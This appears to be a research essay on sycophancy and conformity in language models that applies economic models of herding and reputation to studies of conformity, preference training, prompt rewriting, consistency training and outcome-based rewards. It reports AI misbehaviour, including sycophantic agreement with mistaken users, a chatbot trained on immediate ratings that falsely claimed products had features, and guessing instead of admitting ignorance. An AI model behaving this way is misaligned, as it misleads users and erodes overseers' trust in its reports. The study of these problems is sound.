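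Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 openly available models. Each model answered alone, then answered again after hearing that several other models agreed on a different answer. When the group was unanimously wrong, the models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact without options. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked leading models one question many times, with and without an invented consensus. They also found conformity, and repeating the question let them measure how far the whole distribution of answers moved, rather than only whether a single answer changed.

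Asch's participants could see that the group was wrong, so their conformity is hard to explain as learning. But a model asked for an obscure fact should usually defer to several competent models if they really had agreed independently. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured resistance to the group and also how often a model accepts the group's correct answer after making a mistake. With only the first measure, a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly, even though the group could never correct it.

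Some evidence still suggests that models yield to the group when they shouldn't. Hashemi and colleagues report that Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found a wrong consensus spoiled correct answers more than a correct consensus repaired wrong ones. A sensible agent should show the reverse, since it will usually be surer of its correct answers than of its mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues also cite Zhu and others (2025), who found that models conformed more when the group was larger, when it sounded more confident and when the model was less certain. As with deference to users, either statistical herding or career concerns could explain all three effects.

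Agents in a group may conform without modeling one another. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The researchers measured how one agent responds to each possible number, and from that response alone they successfully predicted how far posts would spread through whole networks, including the point at which a post takes off. In this setting, a fixed reaction to the displayed number was enough to explain the cascade, without assuming that agents think about reputation or about what others know.

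### A payment for agreeing

Experimenters can also make agreement profitable. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) adapts a game from research on people. In this version, 36 agents in a network choose between red and blue for up to 50 rounds. Half prefer red and half prefer blue. If all 36 settle on one colour, those who prefer it earn £0.20 each and the others earn £0.15. Without unanimity, everyone earns nothing. Each agent sees only its neighbours' colours, and in some conditions agents can send messages.

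Agents in this game rarely do better by insisting on their own colour, which makes sense only if it is at least three-quarters as likely to end in consensus as giving in. Yet six openly available models reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%, compared with between 18% and 95% in similar experiments with people. Larger models did no better. When agents could message the entire network, the version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights reached consensus in all 30 games, and the version with 72 billion weights in none. In one condition the larger model never left its preferred colour, so it earned nothing.

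GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, reaching consensus in 129 of 180 games. It followed the majority of its neighbours more closely and told them what was happening elsewhere in the network. But following neighbours can also prevent consensus. In a network of small, tightly linked cliques, each clique can settle on its own colour, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in none of the 30 games played there without messages.

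Copying in this game fits neither kind of herding, because agents are rewarded only for matching and have no truth to learn from others and no evaluator to impress. Jones and colleagues also kept the rewards fixed while varying the network, the messages and the agents' preferences, so their study cannot show that the reward caused the copying. They cite earlier work by De Marzo and others that found models following the majority when there was no conflict of preferences. The study does show that a stated reward for agreement is often too weak to produce it, which is a problem for any theory in which models agree because of what they stand to gain.

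Experiments that give agents a reputation mostly concern conduct. In *Bias Cascade*, making agents' records of helping each other public had the expected effect in 40% of comparisons and the opposite in 55%, while public records in an online trading task had the expected effect in 90%. An agent may protect a reputation for delivering goods without trying to look clever. Researchers could look for reputational herding by giving AI agents the coin-toss test, in which only the copier knows that the earlier choice was random.

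### Agreement without copying

Human advisers who give the same answer have usually learned the same facts, seen each other's advice or wanted to please the same person. Copies of a language model can also agree because they are the same network.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents choose every day among 20 carriers. The agents had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability, and on the first day they could not see each other's choices. Random choice would have given each carrier 2.5 requests on average, but the most popular one received between 14 and 37, depending on the run. Given the same set of carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. Ezaki and colleagues write that "the cascade is complete at t = 0", meaning that the agents converged before they could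 copy each other, whereas in herding theory people converge by watching what others choose.

The common choice was not necessarily a bad one, since in one market the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers. But it could not carry everybody's goods, and over the following weeks full trucks and rising prices led the agents to choose different carriers again. Unlike in the song experiment, displaying each carrier's popularity had no clear effect on concentration, perhaps because the agents could also use prices and ratings. Splitting the agents among the three companies' models did not clearly reduce concentration either, although each of these comparisons rested on only five runs.

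The song experiment hints at the same thing. On a scale from 0, where all songs are equally popular, to 1, where one song has nearly all the popularity, the models' independent worlds averaged 0.45 and the human ones 0.19. Despite their different personas, the agents had much more similar tastes than people did before any of them saw a count. The size of the gap is uncertain because the songs and the task differed between the two groups. Without the independent worlds, an experimenter would have mistaken this similarity for herding.

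Preference training seems to make copies of a model more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 among agents that run on the same model and bet on future events. The researchers also compared Tülu 3 models before and after preference training, and found that it raised the correlation by 0.24 in the smaller model and 0.28 in the larger. This would be expected if training moves every copy towards answers that the same raters liked. The copies would then share any bias towards the raters' opinions, so comparing their answers would not reveal it.

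Correlation quickly destroys the value of a crowd. If n forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.70, five agents are worth 1.3 independent ones, and 100 agents are worth 1.4.

### Five votes from one model

Shared origin also changes how much an evaluator can learn about ability from agreement. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers who agree look more able. Suppose each of two managers is able with probability one half. Two able managers always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time, so agreement raises the probability that a given manager is able from 50% to 60%. Two copies of one model agree whether the model is good or bad, so their agreement should leave the evaluator's estimate at 50%. A copy that cared about its reputation would gain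 nothing by agreeing, unless the evaluator wrongly treated the two as separate advisers.

Treating copied answers as independent can make a company overconfident. Suppose a company asks five agents whether a contract is valid, and each agent is right 70% of the time. Before asking, the company thinks either answer is equally likely. All five agents say yes. If they judged independently, the odds that the contract is valid are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. If they always give the same answer, five answers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 70%.

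Now a lawyer who is right 80% of the time says that the contract is invalid. A company that counts five independent votes still puts the probability that the contract is valid at 95% and signs, while a company that counts only one vote puts it at 37% and doesn't sign.

Real copies of a model fall somewhere between identical and independent, because language models choose their words partly at random and agents may receive different prompts. Random variation only partly prevents shared errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times in ten, five attempts will all give that answer 59% of the time. Suppose that five agents share a single answer on half of all questions and judge independently on the other half. A unanimous yes then raises the probability that the contract is valid only to 74%. A vote of four to one would raise it to 93%, because a split shows that the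 agents judged this question independently.

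## Does hiding the evaluator's opinion work for AI?

Hiding the user's opinion makes language models less sycophantic, but it doesn't remove agreement that comes from training or from other clues about the user. It can also make answers worse when the user knows something relevant. Developers can hide an opinion by keeping it out of the prompt or by training the model to ignore it.

### Why hiding makes a yes-man honest

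In the yes-man example, the worker's signal was 10, his glimpse of the supervisor's opinion was 4, and he reported 5. Without the glimpse, the contract still pays him only for agreeing with her, but his own signal is now his best clue to her opinion, because both are estimates of the same truth. He therefore reports 10.

This remedy weakens if he can guess her opinion from her background or past decisions. Suppose his guess is again 4, with an error variance of g. His signal has a variance of 5 as evidence about her opinion, so his report gives the signal a weight of g/(g + 5). A supervisor who understands this can recover the signal with an error variance of 1 + 25/g, then combine it with her own opinion.

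| Error variance of the worker's guess | His report | Variance of the supervisor's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| He has no guess | 10 | 0.8 |

Even a very rough guess, with an error variance of 20, makes the supervisor's final estimate 80% more variable than full hiding would.

Honesty is more fragile when the answer is yes or no. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, an expert's signal is right 70% of the time, and the evaluator never learns the truth. She is 80% confident in one answer and right 80% of the time, but the expert doesn't know which answer she favours. His signal matches her opinion in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases, so he does best to report it. But if something like her profession correctly predicts her opinion more than 62% of the time, he will follow that clue whenever it conflicts with his signal.

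Hiding the evaluator's opinion can also reduce sycophancy in a model that has no career concerns. If the model agrees out of habit, hiding the opinion removes whatever triggers the habit. A more informative experiment changes how the prompt expresses the opinion but keeps it visible to the model. A model that agrees to gain approval should then behave as before, whereas one that agrees out of habit might respond differently to the new wording.

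### Asking instead of telling

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of both kinds for *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions, which varied in their position (for or against the claim), how certain they sounded, and whether they began with "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two models graded the answers from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults.

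Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. By the study's estimates, the odds of a higher sycophancy score were about 2.6 times as great for a statement of conviction as for a plain statement. Writing "I" instead of "the user" raised those odds by only about a quarter.

The researchers then tried several ways of reducing sycophancy. The table converts their estimates into reductions in the odds of a higher score. The comparison in the first row covers only assertions that began with "I".

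| Change | Does the answering model still see the opinion? | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|
| The model restates "I believe" as "the user believes" | Yes | 21% |
| The prompt tells the model to answer without being sycophantic | Yes | 46% |
| The model restates the assertion as a question, then answers it | Yes | 62% |
| Another model turns the assertion into a question and passes on only the question | No | 81% |

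Hiding the opinion completely worked best, but restating the assertion as a question had much of the same effect, even with the original still in the prompt. A yes-man who already knew the boss's opinion would have just as much reason to agree after rephrasing it. The result therefore fits a habit that depends on the form of the prompt better than a search for approval, although the restatement may also act as an instruction to treat the matter as open.

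The gap between questions and assertions partly reflects the scoring. A neutral question states no opinion, so an answer to it can hardly score high for excessive agreement, even if it says the same thing as an answer to the assertion. Most answers were also only mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1 out of 15. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether rewriting makes answers more accurate. Dubois and colleagues caution that they used artificial prompts and single replies, and that automatic rewriting could subtly change the user's meaning.

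Another way to recast an opinion is to attribute it to somebody else. The models Wang and colleagues tested agreed less with "they believe" than with "I believe". But this hides the user's opinion only if the model takes the words literally, and a user who writes that "a friend" wants to quit a job may well be describing themselves.

Blind review applies the same idea to finished work, by not telling the reviewer whose work it is. The closest evidence comes from *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much more positive a model's feedback becomes when the user owns the work. Among five open models with seven to nine billion weights, the gap ranged from 0.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 11.4 for Mistral 7B, so blind review should help some models much more than others. But it can fail for the same reason as the imaginary friend. People who ask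 a chatbot for comments on an essay have often written it themselves, so the model may guess whose it is.

### Guessing the user's view

Political opinions offer a fairly direct test of whether models use such guesses. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students ask a chatbot whatever they normally would for two weeks. The students averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked models to explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as abortion and trade, with and without a student's conversations in the prompt. Each student rated from 1 to 4 how closely the explanations matched their own politics.

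The conversations alone did not significantly change how closely the model's explanations matched the student's politics. But the match was roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points closer when the model could infer those politics accurately. Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at their views as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. An adviser who wanted approval would behave this way, but so would a model that took on a character with the student's outlook.

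Jain and colleagues also tested personal advice, using ten disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the writer in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not hint that the writer was at fault. Besides the full conversations, they tried a memory profile, a short summary of the user like those many chatbots keep.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the conversations | Change with a memory profile |
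|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Some of this increase had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. The effect of the memory profiles is also hard to interpret, because the prompt that supplied them included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have had a larger effect than anything in the profile.

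In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and measured how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. As a control, they sometimes supplied a different user's profile. This changed the rate little, so the effect depended on the fit between the profile and the message.

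The profile had less effect when a long conversation about mathematics, science and programming separated it from the message, and the rate was then only 2.4 points higher than with no context. But conversations that revealed a person's character raised the rate by about 2 points even when they came from a different user, which is hard to explain as a guess about the user's opinion. The messages also stated the user's claim openly, so the profile added to the effect of a visible opinion, and the experiment didn't test how much it would matter if the opinion were hidden.

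A message's wording also gives clues about its writer. When given no profile of the writer, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. Rewriting such a message as a neutral question would hide the writer's attitude as well as the claim.

Rewriting the latest message to hide the user's opinion does not help if the product then adds that opinion from its own records. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests systems that store a user's belief and later retrieve it for a new task. *PersistBench* (2026) also counts inappropriate influence from attributes the system has only inferred, such as a user's political leaning. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats directly, and the step that extracts memories from a chat contributed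 substantially. One reason may be that a summary turns a passing remark into a plain statement of the user's belief, which makes the belief clearer to the model. To hide opinions, a developer would also have to filter these memories, or leave them out when a question calls for a factual answer.

### What training has already built in

Jain and colleagues gave models descriptions of disputes, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Even with no other information about the user, the models found no fault with the user in 30% to 73% of their answers. They may have inferred from the description what the user hoped to hear. But preference training may have taught them that people who ask such questions generally like reassurance. In that case, hiding one user's opinion changes little, just as a worker who never meets a supervisor may still know what supervisors usually think.

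How strongly training teaches this lesson depends on who rates the answers. For each of three datasets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the share of cases in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
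| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement involved claims that deserved agreement. But visitors to the public website often preferred agreement with mistaken moral judgements, while the international annotators slightly preferred disagreement. The researchers did not train models on these collections, so they could not show how much of this difference would appear in a model's behaviour.

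The researchers trained a small Llama model with an AI judge. Another model, Claude Opus, wrote the judge's instructions for rewarding values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its instructions for "social harmony" favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of the Llama model to promote the value and another to promote its opposite. The copies trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to promote the opposites.

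The researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 random values had effects in both directions, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about training in general. But once a judge's taste has shaped the model's weights, taking the user's opinion out of the prompt does not undo that influence.

### When the user knows better

Hiding the user's opinion also withholds what the user knows from the model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model alone would be right 55% of the time and the user 80%. If the model saw the opinion and weighed it properly, it would side with the user and be right 80% of the time instead of 55%. If the model were right 90% of the time and the user 60%, the opinion should never change the model's answer, so hiding it would not reduce its accuracy.

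A developer who hides every user's opinion from the model ignores differences in who knows more. Hiding is most useful when the model does, as with a school physics problem. It is riskier when people ask about their own health, work or family, because they often know facts that the model does not.

A rewritten prompt can avoid much of the loss by keeping the user's facts and dropping only the conclusion. If a user writes, "I'm sure this mole is harmless, because a dermatologist checked it last week," reducing this to "Is this mole harmless?" discards the best evidence in the message. A better rewrite would mention the examination and leave out the user's certainty. The assertions that Dubois and colleagues used contained no supporting facts, so their experiment could not show whether automatic rewriting preserves such facts.

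A fair test would include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and compare how accurate the answers are when the user's opinion is hidden with how accurate they are when it is visible.

### Training a model to ignore the opinion

A developer can train the model to answer as if the opinion were missing, instead of rewriting each prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested two ways of doing this. Both pair a clean prompt, which contains only a question, with a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue favoring a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

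The first method, bias-augmented consistency training, works on the model's answers:

1. The model answers the clean prompt.
2. The developer pairs this answer with the wrapped prompt.
3. Further training makes the model more likely to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

The second method, activation consistency training, works on the numbers passing through the network. It makes them more similar for the two prompts by reducing

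average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the set of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and h₀ is the same set before training. The average covers every layer, but only the positions in the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

An employer could hardly use either method on a person, because nobody can see what the worker would have reported without knowing the boss's opinion. A developer can run the same model with and without the evaluator's opinion in the prompt and compare the results. The developer also doesn't need to know the correct answer, since the target comes from the model itself.

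Irpan and colleagues tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models avoided sycophancy.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
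| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The open Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already fairly resistant, improved by only about 3 points with the first method, and its gain with the second was within the margin of error. Accuracy without a user's suggestion mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly. The clearest exceptions were with training on activations, where this accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.8% for Gemini and from 61.0% to 58.6% for the smallest Gemma.

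The source of the target answers mattered a lot. When the researchers trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, its ordinary accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. Gemini also became more sycophantic when they used its own answers in preference training that rewards the clean answer over the wrapped one.

Similar answers did not require similar processing inside the network. In the smaller Gemma 3 model, training on answers reduced sycophancy but moved the activations for the two prompts further apart. The user's opinion therefore still affected the model's internal processing in some way, but the answers followed that opinion less often.

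Consistency training shares the weaknesses of hiding. If the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, or already reflects what raters liked, training teaches the model to repeat it. In the main test, the user's suggestions were always wrong, so the results don't show whether the trained models still accept correct ones. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much. Some evidence supports this concern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that disabling weights involved in sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

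### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Mohsin and colleagues tried to prevent this by training models to respond to evidence as well as to resist pressure. They set two requirements. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a question Q, let P be pressure from the user, and let C and C′ be passages of evidence that support opposite conclusions. The model should satisfy

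- pressure independence: π(y | P, C, Q) = π(y | C, Q);
- evidence responsiveness: π(y | P, C, Q) ≠ π(y | P, C′, Q).

A model's answers should stay the same when pressure is added and change when the evidence is swapped. A model that always gives the same answer meets only the first requirement.

The researchers built 800 sets of prompts about mathematics and physics, as well as politics and other matters of opinion. In one set, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One passage describes a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working, and the other cites research that found a fall in the labour supply. The user always argues for the policy, whether as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

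The models first learned to imitate answers given without pressure, then went through reinforcement learning with a five-part reward. A separate language model estimated whether one text implied or contradicted another. Its baseline for comparison was the answer given to the same question and evidence without pressure.

| Part of the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rewards answers that do not contradict the baseline |
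| Context fidelity | Rewards answers that the baseline implies |
| Position consistency | Rewards siding with the evidence when it opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | Penalises hedging and support for the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness | Rewards agreement with the baseline again, in mathematics and physics only |

The combination matters because a model could easily score well on a single part with bad answers. A vague answer contradicts nothing, for example, so it would score well on pressure resistance alone. When Mohsin and colleagues removed pressure resistance from the reward for Llama 3.1, the model's answers shifted about five times as much under pressure. Without the agreement penalty, hedging and automatic agreement returned.

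The full method produced small gains on the researchers' own test, where most models had little room to improve. Across seven models, the share of answers in which the model kept its position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. The gains were larger on a test that the training had not covered, in which the prompt includes a suggested wrong answer. Sycophancy on that test fell from 69–80% to 53–64% in the five models tested.

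The evidence that training made models more responsive to evidence is weak. The paper defines its two measures of responsiveness one way in the main text and another way in an appendix. The main text says that higher scores are better, but in a check with artificial answers, those that always sided with the user scored about 0.75 and 0.77, while those that ignored the pressure and followed the evidence scored almost zero. These scores therefore can't establish whether the training worked as intended.

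The first requirement, pressure independence, also goes further than Bayes' rule. Mohsin and colleagues count a user's pharmacological reasoning as evidence and a bare appeal to being a doctor as pressure. Yet if economists are right about some policy question 75% of the time, an economist's opinion should triple the odds of the answer they favour. A model that satisfies pressure independence gives that opinion no weight. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so it may also push a model towards needless disagreement. After training, Llama 3.1 was slightly less positive about the user's work than about other work.

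On a separate test of personal advice, excessive validation and indirectness became less common, but models were still as likely to accept a misleading framing or take the user's side in a moral conflict. Avoiding these failures requires a model to challenge an assumption. A user who asks how to make a selfish friend apologise, for example, has not stated an opinion that the model could learn to ignore.

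## Do the other remedies work for AI?

Outcome verification has the best evidence of the remaining remedies, but it only works for questions whose answers somebody eventually learns. The others rest on assumptions that language models only partly meet. When these other remedies succeed in experiments, the economic theory often doesn't explain why. All the remaining remedies can leave the user's opinion in the prompt, because they change what the evaluator rewards or what the parties can see of each other's work.

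### Judging advice by what happened

An adviser who expects the evaluator to learn the truth has no reason to repeat an opinion he knows to be wrong. A developer can create the same incentive in training by rewarding correct answers instead of answers that raters like. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried this on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. They asked it 100 true-or-false test questions with and without a user's opinion. Before training, the opinion changed 23% of the answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, it changed 5%, and accuracy with an opinion present rose from 80% to 97%. Training the model to imitate correct answers did at least as well with about a sixtieth of the computation. The fall from 23% to 5% is large, but small differences between methods mean little with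 100 questions and one training run per method.

Developers can also avoid a weakness of verification with human experts. An expert who wants to be proved right names the more likely answer and keeps quiet about evidence against it. A developer can instead ask for a probability and reward the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability that its evidence supports, such as 63%.

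Most advice can't be checked against an answer key, but much of it can be judged by its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to help customers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model played the customer and compared the service from different conversations. It usually did this straight after the conversation, but in the alternative method it first learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The researchers scored each decision at −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

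With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the value of the decisions fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim that the products had features they lacked. With delayed ratings, both rose. The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
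| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that delayed feedback discourages false optimism, but weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the customers had stated needs rather than mistaken beliefs. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version with immediate ratings 0.700 and the version with delayed ratings 0.667.

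The experiment also used a catalogue to determine each outcome, but when a user asks whether to leave a job, another model has to simulate what would follow. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to mislead this simulator, which never reads the conversation. Training could still, however, teach the chatbot to match whatever the simulator tends to predict, much as the worker in the yes-man model matches the supervisor's opinion.

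### Advice that prevents its own test

In the human study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable would have escaped detection. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) analyses experts who can exploit this. In its example, an adviser warns an investor against a start-up, and if the start-up remains unfunded, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

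Suppose 40% of start-ups would succeed. Half of all analysts are able and receive a correct signal 90% of the time, while the other half receive one 50% of the time. An analyst who receives a favorable signal puts the chance of success at 61%. If she recommends investing, the investors learn whether she was right, and her expected reputation, meaning the probability they assign to her being able, is 0.46. If she advises against it and they trust her, they don't invest and never learn whether the start-up would have succeeded. Her reputation is then 0.54, because investors expect able analysts to receive unfavorable signals more often than the others do. If investors learned the outcome even without investing, her expected reputation after this false warning would be only 0.35.

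An expert's fame can make the distortion worse. A famous analyst's warning may stop everybody from investing, so nobody finds out whether it was right. If the analyst were less well regarded, a few people might invest anyway and reveal the truth. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. They expect less distortion where experts compete or customers publish reviews, because the audience then has other ways to learn the truth.

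Training on outcomes therefore has to include what would have happened if the user had ignored advice to do nothing. Real customers can rarely provide this information, but a simulation can. One version of Liang and colleagues' training gave the rater all the outcome information.

### Getting an expert to admit ignorance

Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, model experts who may be asked a question that nobody could have answered in advance. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it is not. An incompetent expert learns neither. Checking the facts afterwards never makes uninformed experts say "I don't know", but checking whether the question was answerable can.

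To see why, suppose half of all experts are competent, a quarter of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. The table gives the reputation an uninformed expert can expect from an evaluator who believes experts are honest.

| What the evaluator checks | Which expert | "I don't know" | A guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | Any uninformed expert | 0.43 | At least 0.50 |
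| Whether the question was answerable | Competent | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 0.38 | 0.25 |

If the evaluator can only check facts, a guess is right half the time and then looks like knowledge. Guessing would therefore be worth 0.50 even if a wrong answer ruined the expert's reputation. Backus and Little argue that a wrong answer shouldn't be that damaging, because competent experts without an answer have just as much reason to guess. An evaluator who learns that the question was unanswerable can judge the expert better, because a competent expert would have known not to answer it, so any answer points to incompetence.

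A training reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else has the same flaw, because a guess sometimes scores 1 and admitting ignorance always scores 0. The developer can partly fix this by scoring a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. An evaluator of human experts cannot set reputations this way, because a reputation is what the evidence supports. To teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions as well as its own ignorance, the developer needs examples that people know to be unanswerable.

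### Weaker incentives and fixed rules

Prendergast's firm could keep its workers honest by giving up incentive pay. Prendergast and Topel reach a similar conclusion about supervisors who favour some workers over others. Firms in their analysis make pay depend less on the supervisor's assessment and rely on bureaucratic procedures, even though everyone knows the procedures will sometimes give the wrong result. They may also set wages by job instead of by individual assessment.

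For AI, a weaker incentive means optimising less for raters' approval. In the earlier example based on Shapira and colleagues' work, light training made agreement with a false belief only slightly more common, while heavy training made it nearly universal. Agreement also becomes more common as a developer generates more answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If one answer in five agrees with the user and agreement always scores higher, the best of four answers will agree 59% of the time and the best of 16 will agree 97% of the time.

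Liang and colleagues' chatbots fit this account, since the gap between satisfaction and usefulness grew as training on immediate ratings continued. Stopping sooner would have kept the gap smaller. But weaker training loses improvements that raters were right to reward, much as a flat wage reduces effort. It also doesn't remove any tendency to agree that the model learned before anyone rated its answers. A fair test would be to train copies of one model with different strengths of optimisation and measure both sycophancy and usefulness in each.

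The counterpart of a bureaucratic procedure is a rule that limits the rater's discretion. For example, a developer could bar raters from scoring an answer that endorses a known falsehood above one that corrects it. Such rules can give bad results in cases the developer didn't anticipate. Mohsin and colleagues penalized agreement with the user during training, even when the evidence supported the user.

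### Concealing what the adviser did

Agents can make worse decisions when their evaluators see more. Andrea Prat's 2005 work on transparency distinguishes between seeing a decision and seeing its consequences. When evaluators can see the decision itself, an agent may ignore his own information and do what people expect an able agent to do.

Suppose launching and shelving a product are equally likely to be right, and half of all managers are able. Able managers receive the correct signal 80% of the time. Less able managers receive a signal to shelve 70% of the time, regardless of which choice is right. A manager who receives a signal to shelve is 62.5% confident that shelving is right. If the owners assume that managers follow their signals, his expected reputation depends on what the owners see.

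| What the owners see | If he shelves | If he launches |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether he was right | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| What he decided and whether he was right | 0.42 | 0.52 |

If the owners can see a manager's decision, he launches even when his own evidence is against it. Launching makes him look able, because able managers more often see a case for it. The owners would do better to commit to looking only at whether he was right.

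The AI counterpart is to score a task only by its result, not by the model's reasoning or intermediate steps. Rewarding those steps could favour reasoning that looks like a capable model's over reasoning that follows the evidence. In the closest experiment on sycophancy, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad hid the answer from the user, which made little difference. But they changed what the prompt said about the audience, not what training rewarded.

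Concealment seriously weakens oversight. A developer who saw only the satisfaction ratings for Liang and colleagues' first chatbot would have missed its false claims. An agent that operates software can also reach the right result by forbidden means, and a developer can detect this only from a record of its actions.

Developers can reduce the conflict by keeping full records for the people who monitor the model but leaving those records out of the training reward. An employee might doubt an employer's promise to ignore such records, but records that aren't used to compute the reward cannot directly shape the model's weights. They still influence which behaviour survives if developers discard or retrain models because of what the monitors find.

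### Sealed answers and speaking order

A committee can prevent copying by collecting written answers before anyone speaks, or it can let junior members speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen examined speaking order in a 2001 paper.

Suppose a boss consults a senior adviser who is right 80% of the time and two juniors who are each right 70% of the time. The advisers err independently, the two possible answers are equally likely, and all three advisers care only about looking competent. If the senior speaks first, the juniors do best to repeat her answer whatever their own signals are, so the boss is right 80% of the time. If the juniors speak first, they lose nothing by being honest. The boss follows them when they agree and the senior when they don't, and is right 82.6% of the time. Sealed answers lead to the same decisions, but also reveal the senior's signal when the juniors agree. Sealed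 answers are also safer in a larger group, because when juniors speak in turn and the first two agree, the third has reason to copy them.

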